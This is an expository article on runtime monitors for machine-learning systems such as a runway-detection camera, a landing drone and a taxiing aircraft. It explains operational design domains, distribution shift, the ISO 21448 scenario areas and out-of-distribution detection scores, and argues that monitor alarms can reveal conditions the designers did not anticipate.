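# Runtime monitors as a way to discover that a system is operating in an environment its designers did not anticipate

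## What a deployed system assumes about its surroundings

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a deployed system's inputs, internal states, outputs or surroundings and raises an alarm under set conditions. Many monitors compute a score for each input and raise the alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Engineers fit monitors to automated cars, aircraft, robots and online machine-learning services, mostly to stop a bad output before it causes harm. An alarm can also indicate that the system is operating in conditions its designers never considered.

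Every design depends on assumptions about the system's surroundings that must be true for the system to work as intended. In a system with a machine-learning model, designers write down some of these assumptions. The rest come from the training data, and often nobody has stated them.

### The written domain and the training data

The written assumptions make up the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions (such as weather, place, speed and time of day) in which designers intend a system to work. The term comes from driving. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, takes its definition from SAE J3016, the usual reference for driving automation terms, and adds that an ODD may require or exclude certain road or traffic features. Aviation has since borrowed the idea. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Concept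 Paper* on machine learning uses a broad "operational domain" for the whole system and a more detailed ODD for the learned component inside it. The more detailed ODD is needed because the conditions that engineers normally record for a whole system are too coarse to guide the choice of training data.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an ODD for a neural network that draws a box around the runway in images taken during landing, as a step towards computing the aircraft's position. The ODD requires that the runway has distinctive markings, that the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, that nothing hides the runway from view, and that the landing takes place in clear daylight without fog, rain or other bad weather. The cone runs from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out, on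 a descent path of between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and at most 4 degrees to either side, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw.

That specification is fairly tight, but it does not mention snow lying beside a cleared runway, a scratched lens, or a new road next to the airport that looks like a runway from the air. EASA wants applicants to demonstrate that an ODD is complete, but Stefani (2026) objects that an ODD is often a mere list, which is far from showing that tests have covered everything on it. Even perfect coverage would not reveal a parameter that nobody thought to list, because engineers can only measure coverage of the parameters on the list. Requiring a full specification is also circular, as Dario and colleagues point out, since engineers often turn to machine learning precisely because they cannot write one.

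So the examples have to define what the specification cannot. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) quotes a slogan for this, "data is the new specification". The runway network learned from 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, generated with Google Earth Studio. The network may depend on features that those 22 runways happen to share, and no document records what those features are. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) notes that some data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect. Datasets are therefore probably thinnest around the situations that matter most for safety.

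### Three sets that overlap without coinciding

Of all the images that could ever reach the runway camera, the ODD covers those that satisfy the four clauses. The training distribution is the population of images from which the training data are a sample. The model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular model is correct. Retraining (fitting a model again, wholly or partly, on newer or differently chosen data) produces a new scope, which may well lack some inputs that the old one contained. Nobody can map a model's scope exactly, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible input.

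Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution and the model scope inside the operational design domain (ODD), but they present this as a simplification. Training data can fall outside the ODD, as it did in the public dataset they used. Only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images, about 64%, were inside the approach cone, and they discarded the rest. A team that skipped this check would have trained its model partly on approaches the model was not supposed to handle.

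Some constructed cases show how the sets come apart:

| Image reaching the runway camera | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Is the model correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-day approach resembling the synthetic images | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| A similar approach, with the box in the wrong place | Yes | Yes | No |
| Real photograph of a clear-day approach | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| Approach through light fog | No | No | Often |
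| Approach from outside the cone, if the discarded images had stayed in the training set | No | Yes | Uncertain |

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an input unlike the data on which engineers trained the model, whether or not it lies inside the ODD. Dario and colleagues use the term only for unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD, and treat everything outside as a violation of the ODD. Hodge and colleagues use it for nearly any input that a system might handle badly. Their example of a traffic-sign detector in a European car shows that this broader usage groups together failures with different causes. A Chinese road sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. A third sign may appear in plenty of images, but the model failed to learn it because of how the engineers set up the training. The detector may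 make the same mistake on all three signs, but more data would be the obvious remedy only for the rare European one.

### When the inputs change

A distribution shift is a change in the statistical properties of the inputs or in how inputs relate to correct outputs.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but p(y|x), the probability that y is the correct output for input x, stays the same. This happens, for example, when a model trained on daytime images is used at night. The pixels that show a runway are different, but the bounding box still belongs around the runway.

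In a semantic shift, the content of the scene changes. Dario and colleagues include new kinds of object, new attributes of familiar objects, and unusual interactions between objects. For the runway camera, this could be a style of marking that none of the 22 training runways had, or construction vehicles parked on the tarmac. Simple measurements such as brightness can be enough to catch a change in appearance, but semantic shifts are harder to detect because the monitor has to interpret the scene.

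(The relation p(y|x) can change as well. If engineers revised their rule for which stretch of tarmac the box should enclose, the same image would need a different answer.)

Covariate shift can start in the machine itself as well as in the outside world. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of a camera that has begun to blur, a worn mounting that has started to vibrate, and one software module working in Celsius while the rest of the system works in Fahrenheit. They also list sampling bias, where the training data never matched the world, so the mismatch exists even if nothing has changed since deployment.

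Many shifts are harmless, since models often handle inputs unlike any they were trained on. A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error beyond a stated tolerance.

### Known and unknown conditions

The runway camera's designers anticipated fog and excluded it from the ODD. An unanticipated condition is a feature of the deployment world that neither the written ODD nor the training data accounted for. A surprise is an event that, when investigated, reveals an unanticipated condition. The rate of surprises gives some idea of how many such conditions remain undiscovered.

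The car industry's standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. The car may fail to perceive something correctly, or its software may respond badly to a small variation in sensor input. The 2021 draft of the standard lists "insufficiency of specification" among the causes, gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs, and notes that such a gap can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life.

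The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, give the four resulting areas by number:

- Area 1: known, not hazardous
- Area 2: known, hazardous
- Area 3: unknown, hazardous
- Area 4: unknown, not hazardous

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. For the runway camera, fog thick enough to mislead the network belongs in Area 2. Until somebody notices the new road that looks like a runway, it belongs in Area 3 if it misleads the network and in Area 4 if the network ignores it.

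"Known" here means known to the people responsible for the design, so a scenario can change area without anything changing on the road. Discovery moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and a successful fix then moves it to Area 1. Smith's *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* describes a discovery at Kodiak, a developer of driverless trucks. Its engineers used a simulation tool that injects errors into the signals inside the driving software, and found a rare case in which the software misjudged the speed of stalled vehicles. The company estimates that the case would have taken tens of thousands of miles of real driving to occur once. Simulation is an inexpensive way to search, but it can only combine elements that somebody has put into the simulator.

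That is one reason the standard also covers the period after release. Before release, the developer has to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. The recommended methods include exploratory real-world driving and long-term fleet tests, according to the summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). After release, the developer has to run a field-monitoring process, which includes checking whether the earlier estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. ISO added the clause on this operation phase in 2022; it was not in the 2019 version.

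### Guard and instrument

Engineers can use a monitor as a guard, to decide whether to block an output, or as an instrument, to check whether the system's environment matches what its designers assumed. An alarm can be useless for one purpose but valuable for the other.

On a bright, clear day, snow covers the ground on both sides of a clean, fully visible runway. All four clauses of the operational design domain (ODD) hold. If none of the training images contained snow, a monitor that measures brightness raises an alarm even though the network places the box correctly.

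An alarm is false if the condition the monitor is meant to detect is absent, so whether the snow alarm is false depends on what that condition is. If the condition is an error by the network, the alarm is false, and blocking the output would add to the availability cost, which is the share of all inputs that the model handles correctly but the monitor rejects. If the condition is a departure from the design assumptions, the alarm is true, because neither the ODD nor the training data covered snow. The snow is in Area 4 today, but the next snowfall might not be if the sun is lower.

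In heavy simulated fog, an appearance monitor tested by Dario and colleagues rejected many images that the network had handled correctly. These images made up two thirds of the test set. The researchers count such rejections against the monitor, which is fair because they define its aim as detecting and rejecting incorrect predictions. But a monitor could be excellent at revealing unfamiliar conditions and still score badly by these metrics.

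A monitor can also catch a mistake when the environment is one the designers anticipated. Suppose the network misplaces the box on an ordinary image, and a monitor that reads the network's internal activations detects the error. The monitor has worked as intended, but the engineers have learned only about the network and not about the runways.

The two uses also differ in timing. A monitor used as a guard has to act on a single input within a fraction of a second. Engineers who treat alarms as evidence can wait until they have a thousand, then look at where and when the alarms cluster and retrieve the images. A threshold that suits one use may not suit the other.

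Hodge and colleagues come closer to the instrument view, describing monitoring as a way to ensure that design-time assumptions stay valid throughout a system's life. Regulators are moving in this direction too. UN News (2026) reported in June that new UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to monitor and report real-world performance continuously after deployment. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of a draft of the global technical regulation, manufacturers must also investigate safety-relevant occurrences and use what they learn to refine their account of the hazards. A related measure, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dates its submission to 28 July 2026 and sets a six-month period before it can be considered adopted.

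Bensalem and colleagues, who list new operational scenarios "not captured by the training data" among the things monitors can reveal, name three possible responses to monitor information:

- Ignore it. Their example is a misclassified object that makes no difference to how the vehicle steers or brakes.
- Protect the system now, for instance by switching from an advanced controller to a simpler one.
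- Change the design, for instance by adding the new scenario to the training data.

Retraining is one way to change the design. ISO 21448 also provides for modifying the system in other ways, restricting what the function may do, and handing authority over to a person. For the runway camera, the right change might be to add a fifth clause to the ODD.

The responses can also be combined. Bensalem and colleagues' test for ignoring an event is whether it affects the control decision, which suits a monitor used as a safeguard. The snow alarm can clearly be ignored under that test because the aircraft can land, but someone should still keep the images.

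## Checking the operating conditions that designers wrote down

The most direct way to check a system against its written operational design domain (ODD) is to measure the ODD's conditions while the system runs and raise an alarm when one is not met. This first requires expressing each condition as a number. In a railway example from *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), domain experts set limits on image brightness and allowed the part in the image to be up to 30 degrees off its normal angle and up to 5 millimetres out of place.

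Deciding which conditions to list is harder. The method in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) starts from hazards and uses causal chains and fault trees to trace the conditions that contribute to them. This gives engineers a reason for listing each condition, but the method finds only causes that the analysts think of. Practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) had trouble finding suitable conditions. Four of them could not see inside their model, and it was unclear how a model's confidence related to its correctness.

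### A monitor for a landing camera

The German Aerospace Center built a monitor of this kind and flew it on a six-rotor drone, used in place of an air taxi. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the taxi, which must not land while anyone is standing on the landing pad. A neural network searches images from a downward-facing camera for people, and the monitor checks whether the network is working under the conditions its designers intended.

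The team wrote one set of limits for the aircraft and a tighter set, the ODD, for the network:

| Condition | Aircraft | Network (ODD) | Where the measurement comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | Satellite position and a terrain map |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Flight controller |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | Aircraft attitude |
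| Place | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | Satellite position |

Each limit covers a condition that affects the images. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed can blur the picture, and tilt changes a person's outline. Beyond the airfield there are trees, streets and cars. The team chose the values using the available training data and engineering judgement, not by measuring where the network stops working.

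The choice of sensor can introduce further assumptions. Satellite positioning gives height above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, but the size of a person in the image depends on height above the ground. The software therefore subtracts the terrain height, which it reads from a map. If the map is wrong by 5 metres, the height limit will be wrong by the same amount.

For height, speed and camera angle, the rules run in RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, show how to generate such rules automatically. An engineer enters the limits in a graphical tool and exports them as a structured text file. A script then turns each limit into a trigger, which is the condition for an alarm. For height, the file contains bounds of 20 and 50 metres, with warnings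 at 25 and 45. One of the resulting lines reads:

`trigger alt < 200.0 "alt lower bound exceeded"`

The number is 200 rather than 20 because the drone's log records altitude above sea level, so the generated rules add 180 metres to every bound. The log also records altitude in millimetres. At 35 metres above this airfield it would show about 215,000, so a rule using the original upper bound of 50 would raise an alarm for the whole flight, and the matching lower-bound rule would never raise one. Engineers still have to match each ODD parameter to a log column by hand. Language models could help draft rules, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends treating such drafts as proposals, not as evidence of safety.

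Some conditions are easy to write down but hard to measure. A car's ODD may exclude cobblestones, although its sensors can barely distinguish them from concrete. Engineers can define "light rain" by droplet size and rate of rainfall, but a monitor can check that definition only if something on board measures both. Sensors also fail, and an altitude reading stuck at 35 metres satisfies both height rules indefinitely. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore argues that a monitor should distinguish established, violated and unknown conditions, and should treat a condition as unknown when the evidence for it is missing or stale.

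### What follows a violation

In the German system, a safety switch accepts the network's detections only if neither the ODD monitor nor a second monitor, which scores image statistics such as brightness, raises an alarm. An operator on the ground sees the video with the results drawn on it. Torens and colleagues also describe a warning light and a count of images rejected over the previous 30 seconds, to help a pilot decide whether to abort. They had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the flights tested how well the monitor detects violations, not how well the aircraft responds.

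For road vehicles, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats exits from the ODD as inevitable in an open environment. Its safety argument has to show that the car correctly determines each attribute (such as road type or snowfall), recognises when it has left the ODD, and then carries out a "minimal risk maneuver". The response can also be partial. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites work in which a car reduces its functions as it approaches a limit, before its normal performance becomes unsafe. The drone's warnings at 25 and 45 metres similarly give its operator advance notice.

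Suppressing an output protects the landing but leaves no evidence, so somebody also has to store the readings. EASA asks applicants to record the data needed to explain a system's behaviour after the event. If the records showed that a third of all approaches came in at 55 metres, the designers' assumption about how people fly these approaches would be wrong, even if the pilots had handled every one safely.

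### What the flights showed

The team made twelve flights at Cochstedt in October 2022, with mannequins in place of people. They deliberately flew several outside the ODD: one at 80 metres, one at 10 metres, two at 15 metres per second, and two with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. They picked 587 of the 6,993 images at random and labelled them by hand.

Across all the labelled images, the network's precision (the share of its detections that were real targets) was 0.74, and its recall (the share of targets it detected) was 0.51. When the researchers excluded images from outside the operational design domain (ODD), precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

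This is good evidence that the limits, taken together, separate easier conditions from harder ones, but it is much weaker evidence for any single limit. The team planned no flight at a height between 40 and 80 metres, so an upper bound of 45 or 70 would have fitted the results about as well as 50. All the flights also followed the same waypoints at one airfield, and some of the training images came from earlier test flights with a similar task. The network might do worse at an unfamiliar site even within the height, speed and angle limits.

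Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the targets. An ODD monitor raises no alarm for those misses, because the conditions are the ones the designers intended.

### Learning rules from simulated failures

Sometimes engineers know what the system must do but not which conditions will stop it from doing so. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, faced this problem with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. They had no information about its training images. The requirement was simple: the aircraft must come within 2.5 metres of the centreline within 10 seconds and stay there. They learned the monitor's rules from simulated runs, as follows:

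1. They described a range of environments in Scenic, a language for generating scenes. The time ran from 6 am to 6 pm, it rained in a third of the cases, and the aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course.
2. They ran 500 simulations and recorded at each step whether the aircraft met the requirement.
3. They kept only information that a real aircraft could measure reliably in operation.
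4. They labelled each moment by what happened shortly afterwards. A moment counted as safe if, after a gap of 5 time steps, the requirement held in at least 8 of the next 10. The gap gives the aircraft time to react.
5. They fitted a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the conditions that ends in "alarm" or "no alarm". They tuned it to miss fewer dangerous moments, at the price of more false alarms (here, alarms when the aircraft would have stayed close enough to the centreline).

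The first tree used the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised alarms mostly in clear weather between noon and 6 pm, when the aircraft's own shadow caused errors in the network's output. Alarms were much rarer on very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow. No one had written a rule that excluded sunny afternoons. An earlier manual analysis had found the same cause, and retraining on images from sunny afternoons had removed the problem.

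With the first tree in place, the simulated aircraft still left the runway in many runs, near the markers 1,000 feet along it. The researchers examined these failures and found a long stretch of black skid marks covering the centreline. The tree could not have learned this condition because skid marks were not among its inputs, so people had to identify it. Once the researchers added skid marks as an input, a new tree learned to hand control to a backup controller after ten time steps on them.

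*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* extends this approach by using counterexamples to refine the monitor. It uses "operational design domain" (ODD) to mean the conditions under which the model does not endanger the system, whether or not anybody has written them down. These conditions are closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, but the monitor can only approximate them from the features it is given.

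More recent work uses learned monitors to choose between several networks. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, gave a simulated car 15 steering networks, each trained in different conditions. The monitor picks the network least likely to break the safety rule in the current weather, light and traffic, or hands over to a slow fail-safe controller if it predicts that every network is too risky. When the tests included conditions that none of the networks had trained on, every method broke the rule in more than half of the runs without the fail-safe. The fail-safe helped, but the largest gains came with a setting that allowed a 30% rate of unnecessary handovers. The monitor also had difficulty distinguishing hard rain at noon from hard rain at sunset because their features were so similar.

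### Deriving limits from recorded data

Another option is to derive the limits from records of past operation. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), each record is a point whose coordinates are quantities such as altitude and speed. Around each recorded point the method places a bell-shaped function, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, these functions give the values α₁(x), α₂(x) and so on, and the method combines them into one score:

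α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If three records each contribute 0.5 and the others contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers hold back some records and decide what share of ordinary conditions they will accept excluding by mistake, such as 10%. If they also have examples of conditions that must stay outside, the method narrows the functions near those examples until their scores are low enough.

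The resulting region can have holes and bends, unlike a set of separate ranges. A simpler method wraps the data in a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every point, but this also includes any gaps in the data. Christensen and colleagues tested both methods on an aircraft collision-avoidance system after removing all the records from one region. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from that region, compared with 4.2% for the new method. When the new method also received examples of what to exclude, its rate fell to 0.55%.

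The same system already had a known ODD, so the researchers could check their result against it. For the part that handles vertical manoeuvres, they used 622,110 recorded states. With the 10% setting, over 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But the method accepted only 59% of the test points inside that ODD, because the records never came near large parts of it.

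The monitor would be hard to use as a guard because it rejects so many permitted conditions. It is more useful as an instrument, since an alarm means the current combination of values is unlike anything in the records. A particular altitude and speed might each be within their usual range but never have occurred together, and an engineer writing separate limits could easily miss that. The score also falls gradually, so engineers can set warning zones before the limit.

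Christensen and colleagues state that the region shows where data are dense, not what is safe. A dangerous condition stays inside the region if the fleet has often flown in it without an accident. They have not tested how well the method works when operating conditions differ from those in development, which is the case that matters most for finding unanticipated conditions.

### Checking a number that a proof depends on

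A design can also include a mathematical proof of safety that depends on assumptions about the surroundings. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example. The design assumes that a certain quantity never exceeds 0.2. At design time its real upper bound is 0.15, so the proof applies. In operation the bound turns out to be 0.25, so the proof no longer applies, even though it contains no mistake.

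In their case study the quantity is the speed of an obstacle moving towards a delivery robot, in metres per second. The robot starts to brake when the obstacle comes within this distance:

braking distance = robot's own stopping distance + (assumed maximum obstacle speed × braking time) + buffer

Suppose braking takes 4 seconds. The robot allows 0.8 metres for the obstacle's movement, but an obstacle moving at 0.25 metres per second covers a full metre. The allowance is 20 centimetres short, and whether the robot hits anything depends on the buffer. Aniculaesei and colleagues treat the safety requirement as violated once the assumption about obstacle speed fails. That goes too far, because the proof of safety can stop applying without the robot hitting anything.

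In simulated tests of the monitor, the assumed maximum obstacle speed was always 0.2. When the robot observed a faster obstacle within a set radius, it began to brake. This prevented collisions in some cases that the original proof did not cover. Collisions still happened when the obstacle was much faster than assumed or when the radius was too small. With too small a radius, some collisions involved obstacles that had stayed within the assumed speed. Even when an alarm comes too late for the robot to stop, engineers can learn from it that their speed bound was wrong.

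*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* points out that a reading can satisfy an assumption at one instant without showing that the assumption will hold throughout the next action. Engineers also need a limit on how fast the measured quantity can change between readings.

The measured values are worth keeping as well as the alarms. If the top obstacle speed recorded each month gradually rises from 0.15 to 0.19, no rule has fired, but the surroundings have changed and most of the margin is gone.

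Monitors that check sequences of events can also use assumptions to reach a verdict sooner. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) adds a separate verdict for observations that contradict the assumption. The assumption is the engineers' description of the system, so this verdict means that the description needs refining.

### Conditions nobody named

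A rule can only raise an alarm about a quantity that somebody chose to measure, so a rule-based monitor would not detect the snow beside the runway. Dario and colleagues observe that limits on the whole system do not always match limits on the data, so an aircraft can be at the right height and speed above a kind of scene that was absent from the network's training data. Learning the rules helps find dangerous values and combinations of known features, but it cannot supply a missing feature, as the example of the skid marks showed.

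*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) proposes an architecture that tracks the system's position inside its ODD and has a separate detector for novel events. A novel event sends the system to a safe state and prompts an extension of the ODD. The paper calls the architecture partly speculative.

Engineers can also reduce the limit by measuring effects instead of causes. On the last German flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens. No rule mentioned tape, but the blur removed most of the sharp edges from the images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edge measure never rose above 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 in the comparison images without it. A rule about edges would therefore have caught the tape, and might also catch grease or an out-of-focus lens. The choice of effect matters,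 because brightness, saturation and entropy (used here as a stand-in for contrast) looked much the same with and without the tape. The team had also consulted perception experts and had blur in mind from the start, so the flight tested an unlisted cause of an effect they already expected.

The drone had another broad check, a timer that raised an alarm if the drone took too long to reach the next waypoint. It showed that the drone reached the fourth waypoint late and never came close enough to the last one. A headwind, a weak motor or a position error could all produce such an alarm, so somebody has to investigate the cause. The airfield boundary makes unforeseen objects less likely by keeping the drone in a place the designers have studied, but it cannot detect a new object inside the boundary.

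For the runway camera, engineers could write a rule that raises an alarm if visibility falls while other instruments show no fog, rain or darkness. Smoke, dust and insects on the lens could trigger it, even if nobody had listed them. The rule would not catch the snow beside the runway or the new road that looks like a runway, because neither reduces visibility. To catch those, a monitor has to compare the camera's image with the images the network learned from.

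## Scoring single inputs for unfamiliarity

A detector compares a new image x with the images a network learned from by giving it a score s(x), which is higher the more ordinary the image looks. It raises an alarm if the score is at or below a threshold T. Engineers have to choose T using ordinary inputs, since they have no sample of the conditions they failed to anticipate. Researchers usually pick the T that lets 95% of ordinary inputs pass, so the other 5% raise false alarms.

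They then feed the detector inputs from another source and measure the share that pass. Papers call this share the "false positive rate" because they treat "ordinary" as the positive result, but it is a miss rate, so 20% means that one unfamiliar input in five raises no alarm. Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a less ordinary score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

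### Limits on simple image properties

The simplest detectors do not use the network. Dario and colleagues modelled theirs on the German drone's second monitor. They compute the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges of every training image and fit a beta distribution (a flexible curve over values between 0 and 1) to each property. They then exclude the most extreme values, using a chosen quantile such as 1% as the cutoff. The detector raises an alarm if any of a new image's four values falls outside the remaining range.

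Checking each property separately takes little computation, and an engineer can see at once which property caused the alarm. But the monitor accepts a combination of values that never occurred in training as long as each value is normal. It also ignores what the picture shows. A new road that looks like a runway, for example, would hardly change any of the four values.

### Output confidence and energy

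A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into values that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

In 2017 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using the highest probability a network assigns to any class as the score, reasoning that a network should be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, but often it is not. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained to read handwritten digits. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a confidence of at least 0.95.

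ODIN, a 2018 method, softens the confidence by dividing every logit by a constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax. It also changes each input slightly to raise the top score, which tends to rise more for ordinary inputs. With a temperature of 3 and a cutoff of 0.6, Cheng and colleagues could filter out many of the clothing images and still accept the digits. However, they had the clothing images available when they chose these values, and they criticise testing a detector on only one kind of novelty.

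The energy score, from 2020, uses the overall size of the logits:

score = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

Suppose one input gives logits of 10, 2 and 1, and another gives 2, −6 and −7. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both inputs get a confidence of 0.9995. Their energy scores are about 10 and 2, and the lower score marks the second input as less familiar.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that both scores have a deeper problem because they measure how unsure the network is about which known label to assign. A photograph of two known objects makes the network unsure even though nothing in it is new. The scores separated such photographs from pictures of unknown objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Scores based on the logits also missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average across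 14 image networks, because the networks were confident about them.

### Distance in the model's internal features

Just before the logits, a network represents each input as a long list of numbers, its features. A detector can measure how far a new input's features lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis method, which dates from 2018 in this use, computes the average feature vector μ_c for each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together within classes. The distance from an input with features φ(x) to class c is

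d(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

and the score is minus the distance to the nearest class.

The matrix matters because features are correlated. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An input with values of 1.5 and 1.5 has a distance of 2.4. An input with values of 1.5 and −1.5 has a distance of 45, even though each value alone is unremarkable.

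Nearest-neighbour detectors store the training features themselves instead of averages. They score a new input by its distance to the closest stored examples. This method makes no assumption about how the data is distributed, but the system has to keep and search a large table.

The Mahalanobis formula assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that some networks violate this badly. In one of them, any input with a short feature vector was scored as familiar, whatever the image showed. Black or other single-colour images often produce short vectors, so they can pass as normal. A detector with this fault might accept the frames from a camera with its shutter stuck closed. Müller and Hein scale every feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance, which improved detection consistently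 across 44 image networks.

Scaling cannot supply features the network never learned. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the two overlapped in its features, and the Mahalanobis method reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The road that looks like a runway could cause the same problem, because a network that classifies it as a runway may be using only features the two share.

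Even when the network has learned useful features, the detector lacks the information to choose which ones to weigh. Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to pick the most informative feature directions, which raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions that worked best for one kind of novelty worked worse for others. Engineers can't make this selection in advance for conditions they haven't anticipated, because it requires examples of those conditions.

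### Boxes around normal activations

Another approach records the range of each internal value across the training data. For neuron i, with a small safety margin δ, the limits are

lower limit = smallest value in training − δ
upper limit = largest value in training + δ

Together the limits form a box with one dimension per neuron, and an input outside the box on any dimension raises an alarm. No training input can raise one, which appeals to engineers who want predictable behaviour.

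A box also encloses a lot of empty space. The input with values of 1.5 and −1.5 would fall well inside a box that runs from −3 to 3 on each axis. Later versions therefore group the training data into clusters and draw a smaller box around each. Training examples that the network gets wrong also stretch the boxes, because they tend to be outliers. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) left these examples out, and the share of network errors that its box monitor caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

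Boxes can also support a proof. Cheng and colleagues describe a method that verifies only the later layers of a network, for every combination of values inside the box. The proof depends on each input staying in the box, much as the delivery robot's proof depended on the speed of obstacles, so an alarm means the proof does not cover the current input.

Confidence scores, feature distances and boxes all use signals from inside the network. Dario and colleagues point out that such signals mix information about the input with the network's interpretation of it. An alarm from one of these monitors therefore doesn't show whether the input was strange or the network misread a normal one. For this reason, they reserve the term "out-of-distribution monitor" for methods that look only at the input and its metadata, although most published OOD detectors use the network's internal signals.

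### How well the best detectors perform now

Most tests use ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, as the ordinary data. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, ran 21 detectors on eight image networks, including some of the largest pretrained ones. For EVA02-L, the network that classified most accurately, they report the best detector for each test set:

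| Unfamiliar images | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| NINCO, a set checked to exclude the 1,000 categories | 16.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The last set is 655 images from ImageNet itself that people had mistakenly filed under one of the 1,000 categories; one shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. These images are unusually hard because human labellers got them wrong. However, all four figures overstate how well a monitor would perform in use, because the researchers picked the best detector after seeing the results, which nobody deploying a monitor against unknown conditions could do.

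Large pretrained models have made simple methods much stronger. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) fitted a single Mahalanobis cloud, without class labels, to features from DINOv3, a family of general-purpose vision models. The largest version tested had an average AUROC of 0.991 on six easy comparisons. It scored 0.865 and 0.908 on two harder ones, where the smallest version averaged 0.707. As the model grew, the gap between this method and a more elaborate one shrank from 0.093 to 0.005, so the choice of detector mattered less.

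The approach also works for text. Using features from the language model Qwen3-4B, it scored 0.903 at detecting requests that a digital assistant was not built to handle.

Vision-language models, which compare images with written descriptions, allow a different kind of detector. Engineers give the model the names of the known categories and a second list of things outside them. The score is the share of the image's total similarity that goes to the known names:

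s(x) = similarity to known names / (similarity to known names + similarity to outside names)

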